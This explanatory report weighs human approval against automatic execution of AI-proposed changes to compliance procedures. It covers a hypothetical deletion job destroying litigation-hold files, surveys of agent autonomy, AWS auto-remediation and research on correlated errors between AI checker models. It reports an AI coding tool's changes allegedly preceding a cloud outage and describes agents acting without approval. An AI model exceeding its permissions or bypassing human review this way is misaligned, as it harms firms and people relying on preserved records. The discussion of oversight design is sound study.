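# Human validation versus automatic execution of AI-proposed changes to compliance procedures

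## From a flagged gap to a changed procedure

Regulated firms such as banks, hospitals and drug manufacturers turn the laws that apply to them into written procedures that set, for example, how long staff keep a record or who may open it. When a rule changes, someone has to find and rewrite the procedures it affects. AI systems now do part of this work by comparing new rules with a firm's procedures, flagging the differences and drafting edits. Some can also make the edits. An *AI agent*, a system that plans and carries out actions in other systems as well as producing text, can open a records database and change how it runs.

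People disagree about whether an AI agent should change a compliance procedure before a person has reviewed the change. A *compliance gap* is a point at which a firm's procedures or practice fall short of what a rule requires. A *proposed change* is the specific edit to a procedure, system setting or data operation that the AI system suggests to close the gap. Under *human validation*, a qualified person examines the proposed change and approves or rejects it before it takes effect. Under *automatic execution*, the change takes effect without individual approval, though people will usually have approved a *rule set* beforehand. These written, machine-readable rules specify which changes may run automatically, within what limits and with what checks. Firms can also choose between the two methods according to risk, using a *trigger*. This is a condition, such as a high estimated probability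 of error, that sends some changes to a person while the others run automatically. A *wrong change* is one that leaves the firm less compliant or does other harm, either because the gap was not real or because the fix was faulty.

### An invented example

Suppose a firm keeps copies of customers' identity documents for seven years after the customer leaves. A new rule cuts the period to five years, except for documents the firm must preserve for a court case. The firm's AI system finds the seven-year period in the retention schedule (the firm's list of how long to keep each kind of record) and flags the difference. It proposes shortening the period and running the deletion job on everything older than five years.

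Suppose 12,000 customer files are between five and seven years old. Forty of them belong to customers who are suing the firm, and the legal department has placed these under a litigation hold, an instruction to preserve possible evidence. The hold is recorded in the legal department's own register, which the AI system is not connected to.

The system read the rule correctly. The gap is real, five years is the right period, and the rule requires deleting 11,960 of the files. But the proposed change is wrong for the other forty, because deleting them would destroy evidence, which a court can penalize. To avoid this error, the system needed a fact about the firm that isn't in the regulations.

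### The sequence

The process starts when a rule changes or when the firm does. A new product, or a shortcut that has become habit among staff, can open a gap under a rule that has stood for years. One reason to automate monitoring is the number of regulatory events that financial institutions must track, which *ComplianceNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) puts at over 60,000 a year. Some regulators have begun to publish in a form that software can read directly. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) launched a machine-readable feed of its Handbook in August 2026, according to *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (The Paypers, 2026).

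Next the system has to turn the text of the rule into an obligation that states who must do what, by when, and with which exceptions. The system that Guo and colleagues built looks up related provisions among 12,847 from American securities rules, the European Union's MiFID II directive on investment markets and the Basel III standards for banks. It then identifies the entities a passage names, classifies each statement as an obligation, permission or prohibition, and follows the cross-references. In the retention example, the exception for court cases might be in a different article from the five-year limit, and a system that missed the cross-reference would extract a duty to delete everything.

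Once the system has identified an obligation, it searches the firm's policies for relevant passages and compares them with the obligation. If the passages fall short, it flags a gap, and in *ComplianceNLP* it also scores the gap's severity. Guo and colleagues ran their system alongside a financial institution's existing work for four months, on 9,847 updates, and roughly nine in ten of its flags were correct. The components they describe do not go beyond flagging and scoring gaps, and analysts still decide what to do about them.

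Other products also draft the change. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research systems and commercial tools, lists Regology, which sells agents for regulatory research and change management; V7 Labs, whose product cross-references and verifies compliance; and Akira AI, whose product covers monitoring, risk analysis and policy adjustments. "Policy adjustments" could mean that the software writes a new paragraph for someone to consider or that it puts the paragraph into force, and a firm buying the product would want to know which. In the retention example, the draft consists of a new sentence in the schedule, a new number in the records system and an instruction to the deletion job.

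A person or a rule set then approves or rejects the proposed change. An approved change can take effect immediately or later. A new procedure may have a start date next month, while a new setting is live as soon as someone saves it.

The final step is to check whether the change closed the gap and whether it did any damage elsewhere. Rerunning the original comparison is the obvious check, but it can miss such damage. In the example, the comparison would show that the gap had closed, because the schedule gives five years and the database holds no older files. It would show this even though forty files under litigation hold were missing. Detecting their loss requires information that the original comparison lacked.

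### Where a person can stand

A person can approve before the change takes effect, watch with the power to stop it while it runs, or audit it afterwards.

Of these positions, only prior approval can prevent all of the harm, but the approver sees only what the proposal contains. Someone who is shown the new rule, the old period and the new period on one screen will find all three correct and sign. The forty files will be kept only if the approver knows about the hold register, or if the procedure sends deletions to the legal department, where someone knows about it.

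People can stop a change midway only if they are watching and have time to act. If the deletion job removes 1,000 files a night, a lawyer might notice during the eleven nights after the first, but if it removes all 12,000 in a minute, the power to stop it is useless. Many organisations could not use that power reliably anyway. In EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), a survey of 1,754 senior leaders in business and government, 65% said they could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access, and 52% applied live monitoring to most or all of their agents.

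An auditor who reviews many changes together afterwards can spot a pattern that someone approving them one at a time would miss. The audit comes too late to save files that have already been deleted, but it can prevent the same error in the next deletion run.

Practitioners disagree about which position to rely on. Liu and colleagues describe designs that keep a person as final arbiter, so that someone is legally accountable. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that firms were less certain this can last. At three meetings in late 2025, two with banks and one with insurers, participants thought that AI agents strain the idea of a "human-in-the-loop", and several wanted risk management to put more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes. The Bank had convened the meetings to hear what was holding up adoption, so complaints about existing controls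 were to be expected, and the summary does not record how many participants held each view.

### Three kinds of change

The three parts of the retention proposal differ in how they do their work, and so in how much an error costs.

An edit to the text of a procedure takes effect only when staff read the new wording and act on it. This delay leaves time for someone to object, and *rollback* (restoring the previous procedure or setting after a change has taken effect) only requires reissuing the old version. But rollback can also be slow, because staff who have learned a wrong procedure may keep following it after the firm has withdrawn it.

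A change to a system setting, such as access rights, takes effect at once for everyone the setting covers. *Compliance Management for Federated Data Processing* (Kokash, Belloum and Grosso, 2026) describes a prototype for medical research in which hospitals keep patient data on their own machines and researchers send the analysis to the data. A language model helps to translate legal requirements into access policies in formal languages that software can enforce, and the system records which requirement each policy came from. Researchers try a project out on mock data before it touches real records. This is a sensible precaution, but mock data contain only the cases that somebody thought to include. In the retention example, the deletion job would pass a test that included no held file. A person also approves or rejects each institution that asks to join, though Kokash and colleagues add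 that an AI assistant or a policy evaluation agent could automate this step. If an access policy turns out to be too generous, the hospital can restore the old one in seconds, but it cannot undo the disclosure of records that people read in the meantime.

An operation on data, such as deletion, may be irreversible. Backups help while they exist, but a rule that limits how long a firm may keep identity documents may well apply to the backup copies too. In that case, fuller compliance leaves the firm with less data it can recover.

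A single approval policy for all three is therefore hard to justify. Requiring a signature for every reworded sentence takes up reviewers' time on changes where mistakes do little harm, but if every change runs automatically, the firm will eventually delete something it needed. In the example, the firm might reasonably add the new sentence to the schedule automatically and hold the deletion job until the legal department has compared the list of files with its register.

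The division is harder to draw in working systems than on paper. Many records systems run deletion on a timer and take the retention period from a setting. If an agent changes that setting from seven years to five, the system will delete the affected records that night without further instruction. Similarly, when a firm writes its policies in machine-readable form, as in the Amsterdam prototype, editing the text also changes a setting. A firm that sorts changes by kind therefore has to check what each change will trigger, because the field the agent edits may not make this clear.

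### Practice in 2026

Published figures cover AI agents of every sort, and some of the most detailed come from British finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October 2026, presents the fourth survey on the subject by the Bank and the FCA. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full version, which included detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The agents mostly support decisions that people make and execute, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The breakdown by degree of autonomy below is more informative than the headline figure. Its right-hand column is an interpretation added to the survey's categories.

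| What the agents may do | Share of full-survey firms | Nearest arrangement for a proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% | A person decides and acts |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% | Automatic execution under a rule set |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% | Risk decides which changes a person sees |
| Initiate and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | Automatic execution with few preset limits |

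The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm can have several kinds of agents. Press coverage has focused on the 2%, which is about two of the 105 firms. The 46% matters more for compliance changes because it means that nearly half of these firms already let some software agent act without asking each time, provided it stays within rules that people wrote. The firms appear to limit these agents to modest tasks. Even with plans for the coming year included, no more than 9% expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes.

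These numbers come from a voluntary survey that was due to close on 31 July, as Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) noted when the survey opened. Firms with more to report may have been more likely to respond, all firms reported on themselves, and the data were about three months old when published. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), the top ten respondents accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of those that firms rated highly material. Legal 500 notes that the results describe the participants and not the whole sector, and that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions have changed since 2024. Productivity and coding agents were the most common types, so the percentages don't give a rate for changes to compliance procedures in particular.

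Firms reported stronger controls before deployment than after it, according to Lewis Silkin, and DIGIT reports that only about half had ongoing monitoring, with a similar share having periodic review. The questions were about whole AI systems, not individual changes. Still, a firm that gives up prior approval has to rely on later checks, which many of these firms lack.

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission surveyed 20 large financial institutions and their 78 licensed local affiliates in July and August 2026. According to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*, 30% used agents in their operations, 25% were piloting them, and 90% had connected AI tools to internal systems; the Commission does not ask for manual approval of every action. The difference between 30% in Hong Kong and 80% in Britain is probably partly due to what each survey counted as an agent.

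EY's respondents, who come from government and business at large, go much further than the British firms, with 41% saying their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. EY also asked about regulatory filings, which are closer to compliance work. Among the 6% of organisations that could monitor, detect and recover from errors across most or all of their agents, 46% trusted agents to act on filings without prior human approval, compared with 24% of the rest and about a quarter overall. EY advises companies on such controls, and an executive's statement of trust is weaker evidence than a record of what the agents are allowed to do.

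## The case for human approval of every change

Most of EY's respondents were cautious about regulatory filings, and supporters of human validation would apply the same caution to every change in a compliance procedure. Some of the clearest designs for this come from drug manufacturing. *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues, 2025) describes systems in which a person reviews the model's output and can override it, and only approved decisions reach the production process. Changes to the AI system itself need a written reason, an impact assessment and approval before anyone implements them.

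Financial regulators mostly do not require human approval of every change. FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, lists AI agents acting without human approval as a risk but does not forbid it. The Jersey Financial Services Commission asks for stronger controls where AI acts without real-time approval, which implies that firms may allow this. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, distinguishes six forms of human oversight, of which approval of every decision is the strictest. Anyone who wants human approval of every change therefore has to argue for more than these bodies ask. There are four main arguments for it, and some apply to more changes than others.

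### Judgment about the rule and the firm

Finding a compliance gap takes more than matching two texts. *GraphCompliance* (2025) explains that a provision may inherit its scope from a parent clause or depend on a definition elsewhere. Better software can follow more of these links, but it is harder to supply the facts about the firm that determine how the rule applies. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, an article for FINRA, Ruppert points out that AI agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees.

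In the retention example, connecting the AI system to the hold register would save the forty files. But suppose a former customer has just told a branch manager that she intends to sue. The legal department has not heard about it, so the register does not list her. Under American law, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a lawsuit is pending or "reasonably anticipated", according to The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Defensible Disposition* (2019), a legal research institute's guide to deleting records. Someone has to decide whether her threat is serious enough to trigger that duty, and only the manager knows about it.

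A competent reviewer, following the Sedona Conference's guidance and adding some practical checks, would ask these questions before approving the deletion job:

- Is anyone suing the firm, or likely to sue it, over matters that these files document?
- Has a government body opened or threatened an investigation that might need them?
- Does another law require the firm to keep some of the files for longer than five years?
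- From which date does the system count the five years, and is that the date the rule means?
- What will stop the job from deleting a file under litigation hold, and has anyone tested it?

J.P. Morgan Securities learned the value of that test in 2019. Staff ran deletion tasks on emails from early 2018 while troubleshooting a project to clear out old messages, according to NBC Chicago's report on an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. They relied on their archiving vendor's claim that its coding protected every message the law required the firm to keep, but the vendor had not applied the default retention settings to one email domain. The tasks permanently deleted about 47 million emails, some of them covered by subpoenas, and the firm discovered the loss four months later. The order does not attribute any of this to AI. People ran the deletion,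 and a required sign-off would have helped only if the approver had doubted the vendor's claim.

A person could also exercise the necessary judgment in advance. A lawyer could decide once how the five-year rule applies to the firm, and the monthly deletions could then follow that decision without a new signature each time. Any automated check already contains such a decision. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) presents a tool that monitors language models by turning legal obligations into yes-or-no questions, which moves the judgment to whoever writes the questions. The researcher wrote them without validation from outside experts and acknowledges that experts might contest some of the choices.

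The case for human approval is strongest for the first change under a new rule, when nobody has yet decided what the rule means for the firm. It is much weaker for the twentieth time the firm deletes records under an interpretation a lawyer has approved, provided that someone would notice if the facts changed.

### Someone to answer for the change

A firm cannot transfer its legal duties to software. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, argue that delegating work to AI does not change a company's obligations. The Jersey regulator also holds firms accountable for compliance when they use AI.

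Suppose a judge asks why the forty files no longer exist. An American court would give much weight to whether the firm had taken reasonable steps to preserve them. Under human validation, an officer can explain how she read the rule, whom she consulted and what they told her. If the AI system acted alone, the firm can offer a log and perhaps an explanation that the model generated, but no person who considered the deletion before it happened. Knowing that she may have to explain her decision also gives the officer a reason to look carefully.

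But a person can answer for a change without having approved it individually. Automated share trading already works this way. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which concerned the brokerage Knight Capital, sets out a rule that brokers with direct market access must have controls designed to prevent erroneous orders, and that the chief executive must review and certify those controls. The rule does not require a person to approve each order. Similarly, a compliance officer could sign the rule set and answer for every change it lets through.

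The comparison supports automatic execution less than it seems to, because a compliance procedure is itself a control. Deleting one expired file is like sending one order, but rewriting the retention schedule is closer to changing the controls that the chief executive certified. An executive who certified the controls in January can hardly vouch for them in June if an agent has since rewritten dozens of them and nobody has reviewed the changes.

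Even so, a periodic review of all the changes might be enough for accountability. By itself, accountability requires a named person, a record good enough to explain each change, and rules narrow enough that the person who signs them can foresee what they will permit, but it does not require a signature on every change.

### One error repeated in every case

A clerk who misreads a rule in one customer's file makes one mistake, but a wrong procedure repeats the mistake in every file it governs until someone notices. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, warns that an AI model can repeat a fault across thousands of decisions before anyone notices. Someone deleting the 12,000 old files by hand might recognise the name of a customer who is suing and stop to ask, whereas the deletion job would destroy all forty held files in one run. A reviewer who catches the error before the job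 runs saves all forty with about the same effort as saving one.

Knight Capital is the standard example of how fast such an error can spread. In July 2012, a technician installing new code in the firm's system for routing customer orders failed to copy it to one of eight servers. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new orders carried a flag that had once activated this function, so on 1 August the server started running it. The function had originally stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's request, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that kept count and had not retested the function, so it kept sending them. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

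The SEC found that no second technician had reviewed the installation and that Knight had no written procedure requiring such a review. A second technician might well have noticed the missing code, and so might a simple script that compared the eight servers. The SEC also criticised Knight for lacking automatic controls to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, or to stop trading when the firm exceeded a capital threshold. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The case supports checking a change before it goes live, but it gives at least as much support to automatic limits on what a change can do afterwards.

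Leaving a procedure unchanged can also be an error. While the retention proposal waits for approval, the old procedure keeps 11,960 files for longer than the new rule allows, and that breach is repeated in every file too. A wrong procedure also repeats its error just as often when a human has approved it. The argument does establish that review is more valuable when a change governs many cases and its effects are hard to undo.

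### Separating the proposer from the approver

Long before AI, organisations divided sensitive tasks so that the person who proposed a payment or a system change could not also approve it. This *separation of duties* protects against error, because the second person has not already settled on an answer, and against abuse, because a dishonest employee needs a colleague who will collude or approve the request carelessly.

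According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times reported that an outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 followed changes made by the company's AI coding tool, Kiro. Amazon denies that AI was the cause and blames access controls that a user had misconfigured. It describes the event as a brief interruption to one service in one region. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* reports that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which would normally be required. Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to its live systems. Its explanation of the outage supports requiring that review for changes made by engineers as well as by AI tools.

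People can abuse deletion to get rid of unfavourable records. The Sedona Conference gives the hypothetical example of a manufacturer that routinely discards test results showing its product to be unsafe and keeps the favourable ones. A court may treat such selective deletion as evidence that the firm expected to be sued. In the retention example, a manager who wants the forty files deleted could leave the hold register disconnected and let the AI system propose the deletion. If the same manager approves the proposal, one person has in effect both proposed and approved the change, even though the software drafted it. Separation of duties therefore has to cover whoever configures the AI system.

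A second AI system could in principle act as the approver if it were independent enough to catch what the proposing system missed. Suppose the proposing system gets 50 changes out of 1,000 wrong. A checker that misses one in ten of those errors would let 5 through, while one that tends to make the same mistakes as the proposer, and so misses six in ten, would let 30 through.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.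 When the researchers used one model to grade others, it overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. Multiple-choice questions are very different from retention schedules, but these results suggest that a model from a different supplier may not provide an independent check.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a small single-author preprint, reports a test closer to document review, with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. One such review combined with one by another developer's model found 56.7%, which still left more than four in ten undetected. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by the outside model, so the improvement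 may have come from a stronger reviewer rather than from using two different models.

A second check is independent only if it has information that the proposing system lacked, so adding another model is not enough. Two models that read only the new rule and the retention schedule will both approve the deletion. An ordinary database query that compares the deletion list with the hold register will find all forty files. The firm would also have to prevent the proposing system, and the people who configure it, from altering the check. It could then measure independence by submitting changes it knows to be wrong and counting how many get past both checks.

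A human approver also has to be independent. One who reads only the AI system's summary is hardly more independent than a second model given the same summary. People still have an advantage when the relevant fact is in no database, as with the customer who threatened to sue, and when a proposal looks suspicious for a reason nobody thought to write into a check. Separation of duties therefore rules out letting the proposing system approve its own changes, but it allows an automated approver on matters where the firm can show that the check is independent.

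### What supporters concede

Requiring approval for every change delays some compliant changes. If the new rule is already in force and the reviewer takes three weeks to reach the retention proposal, the firm is in breach for those weeks. Supporters can reply that a late deletion is usually easier to correct than a mistaken one. That is true here, but the argument is weaker when the proposed change would close a security hole or block staff from records they have no right to see.

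Review also costs money, and the cost rises with the number of proposals even if most are trivial. Chandrasekhar and colleagues recommend approval gates but accept that agents need enough autonomy to be useful.

Human approval protects the firm only if reviewers actually check the changes, and this is the most damaging point its supporters have to concede. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, can turn approval into a formality. The firm then bears the delay and cost without the protection, and colleagues may be less careful because they believe someone else has checked. Supporters therefore have to ask for more than a signature. The reviewer of the deletion job needs time to question it, a way to find out what the legal department and the branches know, and the authority to refuse it.

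## The case for executing changes without prior review

Reviewers with the time, contacts and authority to refuse a change are expensive, and a firm has a limited number of them. People who favour automatic execution argue that if these reviewers have to sign off on every change, known breaches stay open while changes wait in a queue, and the reviewers are too busy to examine the few changes that need them.

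### Who argues for it, and how far they go

Under full automation, an AI system would find a gap, write any kind of change to fix it and put that change into force. A much more common claim is that certain narrow classes of change can take effect without review while people approve the rest.

In a letter to the Financial Stability Board, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), a trade body for large banks and other market firms, asked the Board to avoid wording that could require human oversight "in all circumstances". For lower-risk uses, it prefers automated controls, alerts and independent testing to manual steps that add nothing. It also wants oversight judged by whether it works in practice. GFMA does not say whether an edit to a compliance procedure counts as lower-risk, and its members would save money if less human oversight were required.

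Wei You Pan, a field chief technology officer at the database company MongoDB, comes closer to the question in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. He would have a person judge a suspected fraud or a large transfer to a new counterparty, but he thinks an agent that updates an internal workflow within tight permissions may not need approval. However, an internal change can still do harm. The deletion job in the retention example could destroy evidence even though it moves no money and contacts no customer.

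Guo and colleagues plan something similar for ComplianceNLP. In their trial, people reviewed every output. The next phase would give the system some autonomy on low-severity findings, and the final phase would limit human review to critical and major findings.

Products advertised as automatic may also involve more approval than the label suggests. In *Apply regulatory & compliance changes efficiently*, Kontent.ai offers to "apply fixes automatically" across a company's published content, but it also promises review and approval of every change. This is still human validation, because a person approves the wording before the software distributes it to hundreds or thousands of items.

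### Delay, volume, consistency and attention

A compliance gap under a rule in force is a breach every day it stays open, and once the AI system flags it, the firm can no longer say it did not know about it. In the retention example, an intruder who breaks in while the proposal is awaiting approval can copy 11,960 customers' identity documents that the firm should already have deleted.

Guo and colleagues report that their system takes a median of 4.2 minutes to process a document, and that firms usually have more than 30 days to implement a new rule. A firm that flagged the gap between its procedures and the rule when the regulator published it could spend three weeks on approval and still be on time. Delay matters more with an emergency order, or when the firm creates a gap under an old rule, for example by changing a setting, because there may be no grace period.

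One argument for automatic execution is the volume of regulatory events, 60,000 a year. Analysts in the ComplianceNLP trial took 47 minutes to process an update by hand and 15 with the system's help. Processing all 60,000 would take 47,000 hours by hand, the work of nearly thirty full-time staff, or 15,000 hours with the system. No firm is subject to all of these rules, but a large bank is subject to many.

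Far fewer updates lead to a proposed change. In four months the system flagged 1,243 possible gaps, or about 310 a month, for the 12 analysts working with it. If each gap produced one proposal, each analyst would have had roughly one to approve per working day. At that rate, volume is a good reason to automate the reading of new rules, but a poor reason to drop approval. The case for dropping approval would be stronger if each gap required edits to dozens of procedures, or if the institution followed many more than the three regulatory frameworks that ComplianceNLP covers.

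Supporters also point out that software applies a rule the same way each time, whereas people differ. When three compliance experts labelled regulatory sentences for Guo and colleagues using the same 12-page guidelines, their agreement was 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. They agreed least on cross-references between provisions.

This argument holds for ordinary programs, which always give the same answer to the same input, but it is weaker for language models. The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption*, an article about a McKinsey report, gives consistency scores between 72% and 100% across published evaluations. At the bottom of that range, about one run in four returned a different answer to the same input. A firm that wants consistency should therefore have the model draft a change once,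 settle the wording, and use a fixed program to apply it repeatedly.

The most persuasive of the four arguments is that automatic execution leaves reviewers more time for the changes that need it. Suppose a compliance officer has four hours a day for approvals and receives 48 proposals, which allows five minutes for each. If 40 of them only reword sentences and the firm executes those automatically, the officer can spend half an hour on each of the other eight, which is long enough to call the legal department about a deletion job.

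Reviewers already check some outputs less closely than others. In the ComplianceNLP trial, the share of outputs that analysts fully rechecked fell from 78% in the first month to 23% by the fourth, and they concentrated on the severe ones. Supporters of automatic execution would argue that the firm should decide openly which changes get less scrutiny, because otherwise its staff will decide. That requires a reliable way to identify those changes before anyone has read them.

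### Automatic correction of cloud settings

The nearest working precedent comes from cloud computing. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) store files in containers called buckets. If a bucket is open to the public, anyone on the internet may be able to read its files. AWS supplies tools that can find an open bucket and close it without prior human approval.

Detection relies on an exact test. AWS's *s3-bucket-public-read-prohibited* checks two places where a bucket might grant public access, the policy attached to it and its list of permitted users. The bucket passes if neither grants public reading, or if a setting called Block Public Access overrides whichever one does. AWS also defines borderline cases, counting a policy as public if it grants access to a wildcard (a symbol that can stand for anyone) instead of to fixed values. The test runs periodically and whenever someone changes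 the bucket's configuration.

An administrator chooses a remedy for the test in advance and decides whether it will start automatically or wait for a person. AWS provides a list of prewritten remedies, called automation documents or runbooks, and customers can add their own. For an open bucket, AWS offers a runbook that requires only the bucket's name, which the software can fill in when a bucket fails the test. The software never interprets a law or writes a fix.

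In an example of such matching from the AWS Security Blog, a rule runs a function that turns on encryption if a finding's title states that storage should have it. The blog also describes turning findings into tickets for staff to review, so a customer can automate one fix and leave others to people.

The runbook blocks public access to the bucket. A related AWS runbook, which covers a whole account, ends by reading the setting back to show what is in force. Blocking access changes the bucket's configuration, so the original test runs again. If the bucket still fails, the software can retry, up to a limit. If the limit is five attempts in 50 seconds, AWS explains, the software records an exception for that bucket after the fifth failed attempt, which prevents an endless loop.

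In its guide to a broader product, Automated Security Response, AWS tells customers to test remedies carefully outside their live systems before automating them. Customers can automate one remedy without automating the others. AWS's *Enable fully-automated remediations* warns that an automated remedy will run on every matching resource. In August 2026, AWS announced a console where customers can limit automatic remedies by account, region or tag, along with a toolkit that uses an AI assistant to write custom remedies (AWS, 2026). Customers can test these custom remedies before allowing them to run, so the AI system need not devise a fix while working on live data.

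The documentation also covers ways in which automatic correction goes wrong, and each has a counterpart in compliance work:

- Some buckets are supposed to be public, such as one that holds the pictures for a website. AWS's *s3-bucket-level-public-access-prohibited* describes a similar test with a list of permitted exceptions. That list does the job of the hold register in the retention example, and it too is only as good as the people who keep it up to date.
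- Automatic correction works from a periodic snapshot, so AWS warns that it can act on a resource that someone has already fixed. Closing a closed bucket does no harm. A deletion job that used last night's copy of the hold register would delete a file that the legal department put on hold this morning.
- Many customers create their buckets from code. AWS's *solution overview* recommends correcting that code where possible, because a fix to the live bucket alone leaves the two out of step, and the next deployment may reopen the bucket. Similarly, if an agent changes the retention setting to five years but leaves seven in the written schedule, the next administrator who follows the schedule will bring the old period back.

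### What carries over to a written procedure

Automatic correction suits an open storage bucket because software can test for the problem, the fix is always the same, and an administrator can reverse it by changing one setting. When a procedure is written in prose, software usually can't test for problems, the right fix varies, and an administrator can only partly reverse a change.

A worked example from Guo and colleagues shows why. European rules require investment firms to find out about a client's knowledge, experience and finances before advising them. The firm in the example collects some of this information when a client joins. ComplianceNLP flags a gap because the firm's policy does not require staff to reassess the client's knowledge and experience "at each advisory interaction". It recommends adding a "periodic" reassessment.

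There is no exact test for that gap, so the system has to judge what the rule means and whether the policy's wording meets it. The remedy isn't fixed either, since someone must decide who does the reassessment, what they record and what happens if a client refuses to answer. The recommended yearly reassessment may not even close the gap the system describes, because it is still periodic and would miss most advisory meetings. If the same model then compared the new text with the rule, it might well accept its own wording. In the example, an analyst confirms the gap and sends it to a policy review committee.

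Reversal is easier, but reissuing the old policy does not take back advice that staff gave while the faulty version was in force.

Some parts of a procedure resemble cloud settings. A retention period is a number, so software can test whether it exceeds five years and replace it with five. The first two properties hold, and the third holds until the deletion job next runs. If the firm disconnects the job from the setting, so that a new period only produces a list of files due for deletion, changing the number becomes about as safe to automate as closing a bucket. A firm can let more changes run without review by moving such values from prose into settings, but someone still has to decide each value.

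### What the cost figures show

Guo and colleagues estimated the monthly cost of compliance monitoring at their partner institution under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Computing | Analysts | Total | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual work | $0 | $45,000 | $45,000 | Baseline |
| AI system, people review every output | $11,200 | $37,000 | $48,200 | Trial |
| AI system, lighter review of low-severity findings | $11,200 | $22,000 | $33,200 | Projection |
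| AI system, people review only critical and major findings | $11,200 | $9,000 | $20,200 | Projection |

With full review, the AI system cost 7% more than manual work. Analyst costs fell by only 18%, even though the time per update fell by about two-thirds. Guo and colleagues attribute the higher total to reviewing every output. The institution was still running its manual process alongside the system, which may be another reason faster work saved so little.

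The projected savings are less certain than they look in the table. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not verified how the system performs with less oversight, and the projections leave out the cost of wrong changes that a reviewer would have caught. Compared with full review, the cheapest arrangement would save $28,000 a month, or $336,000 a year, so a single wrong change costing more than $336,000 would cancel the year's saving. The later phases reduce the review of findings but do not have the system rewrite procedures, so the figures are only indirect evidence about automatic execution.

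The argument from cost is in tension with the argument from attention, because the whole projected saving comes from spending less on analysts. If the firm moves those analysts to harder cases, as the partner institution has promised to do with affected staff, it gets better scrutiny but keeps paying for their time.

Another figure, used in Pan's column and repeated by The Tribune, is that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of an AI agent's costs. The figure comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, which applies it only to the variable running costs of an agent performing a customer-service task in banking. Charges for the text that the model processes make up another 20 to 25% of those costs. McKinsey counts cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent separately, as fixed costs, so oversight's share of the total is smaller. McKinsey does not state how many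 agents or banks the figure is based on, and the figure does not cover changes to compliance procedures.

The same article suggests that firms can save substantially while keeping oversight. For customer onboarding, McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20% of an agent's runs. In its illustration of a customer opening a bank account, the cost falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30, with two to four teams of people still overseeing the work. According to The Tribune, McKinsey's later report lists checking samples instead of every output as one way to cut costs, but cautions that in regulated banking this is a decision about compliance and risk.

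Rising spending on model usage may also reduce oversight's share of costs, even if oversight gets no cheaper. CNA's *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says* reports that banks' spending on model usage could easily reach 20% of their total labour costs.

### Whether speed spreads errors

Critics reply that software which closes gaps quickly also spreads mistakes quickly, as Knight Capital's did. Supporters can answer that a wrong change spreads just as fast after a person has approved it. The damage depends on how many records a change can reach before someone notices the error, and a firm can limit that number whether or not a person approves the change first.

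Starting with a small batch can limit the damage from a bad change, and it is good at exposing errors that affect most cases or cause immediate complaints. If a tool closes a bucket that a public website depends on, the pictures disappear and customers complain within the hour. Wrongly deleted documents are harder to catch because nobody complains until a court asks for one. If the deletion job had begun with 100 files chosen at random and then paused, the chance that they included even one of the forty held files would have been about 28%, and somebody would still have had to notice that the file was gone.

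Limiting the speed of execution works for changes whose errors are noticed early and are easy to repair. When a change can do permanent damage without anyone noticing, a speed limit helps only if a separate check, such as a comparison with a current hold register, runs before each batch.

### Protecting first and changing later

A firm can often let the AI system apply a temporary measure to protect against a gap immediately, then have a person decide on the permanent change. Closing an open storage bucket already works this way. It protects the files within moments, and staff can decide later whether the bucket should have been public. GFMA asks for similar flexibility with security updates, so that firms can use other protective controls if installing an update immediately would itself create operational risk.

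In the retention example, the system could lock all 12,000 files on the day it finds the gap, so that only the legal department can open them. An intruder using an ordinary employee's account could no longer copy them, and the forty held files would not be deleted. If the lock turned out to be a mistake, an administrator could lift it. But locking the files doesn't delete them, so the firm would still be keeping 11,960 files for too long. The lock therefore needs an expiry date or a deadline for the deletion decision, because the firm could otherwise use it to avoid deciding.

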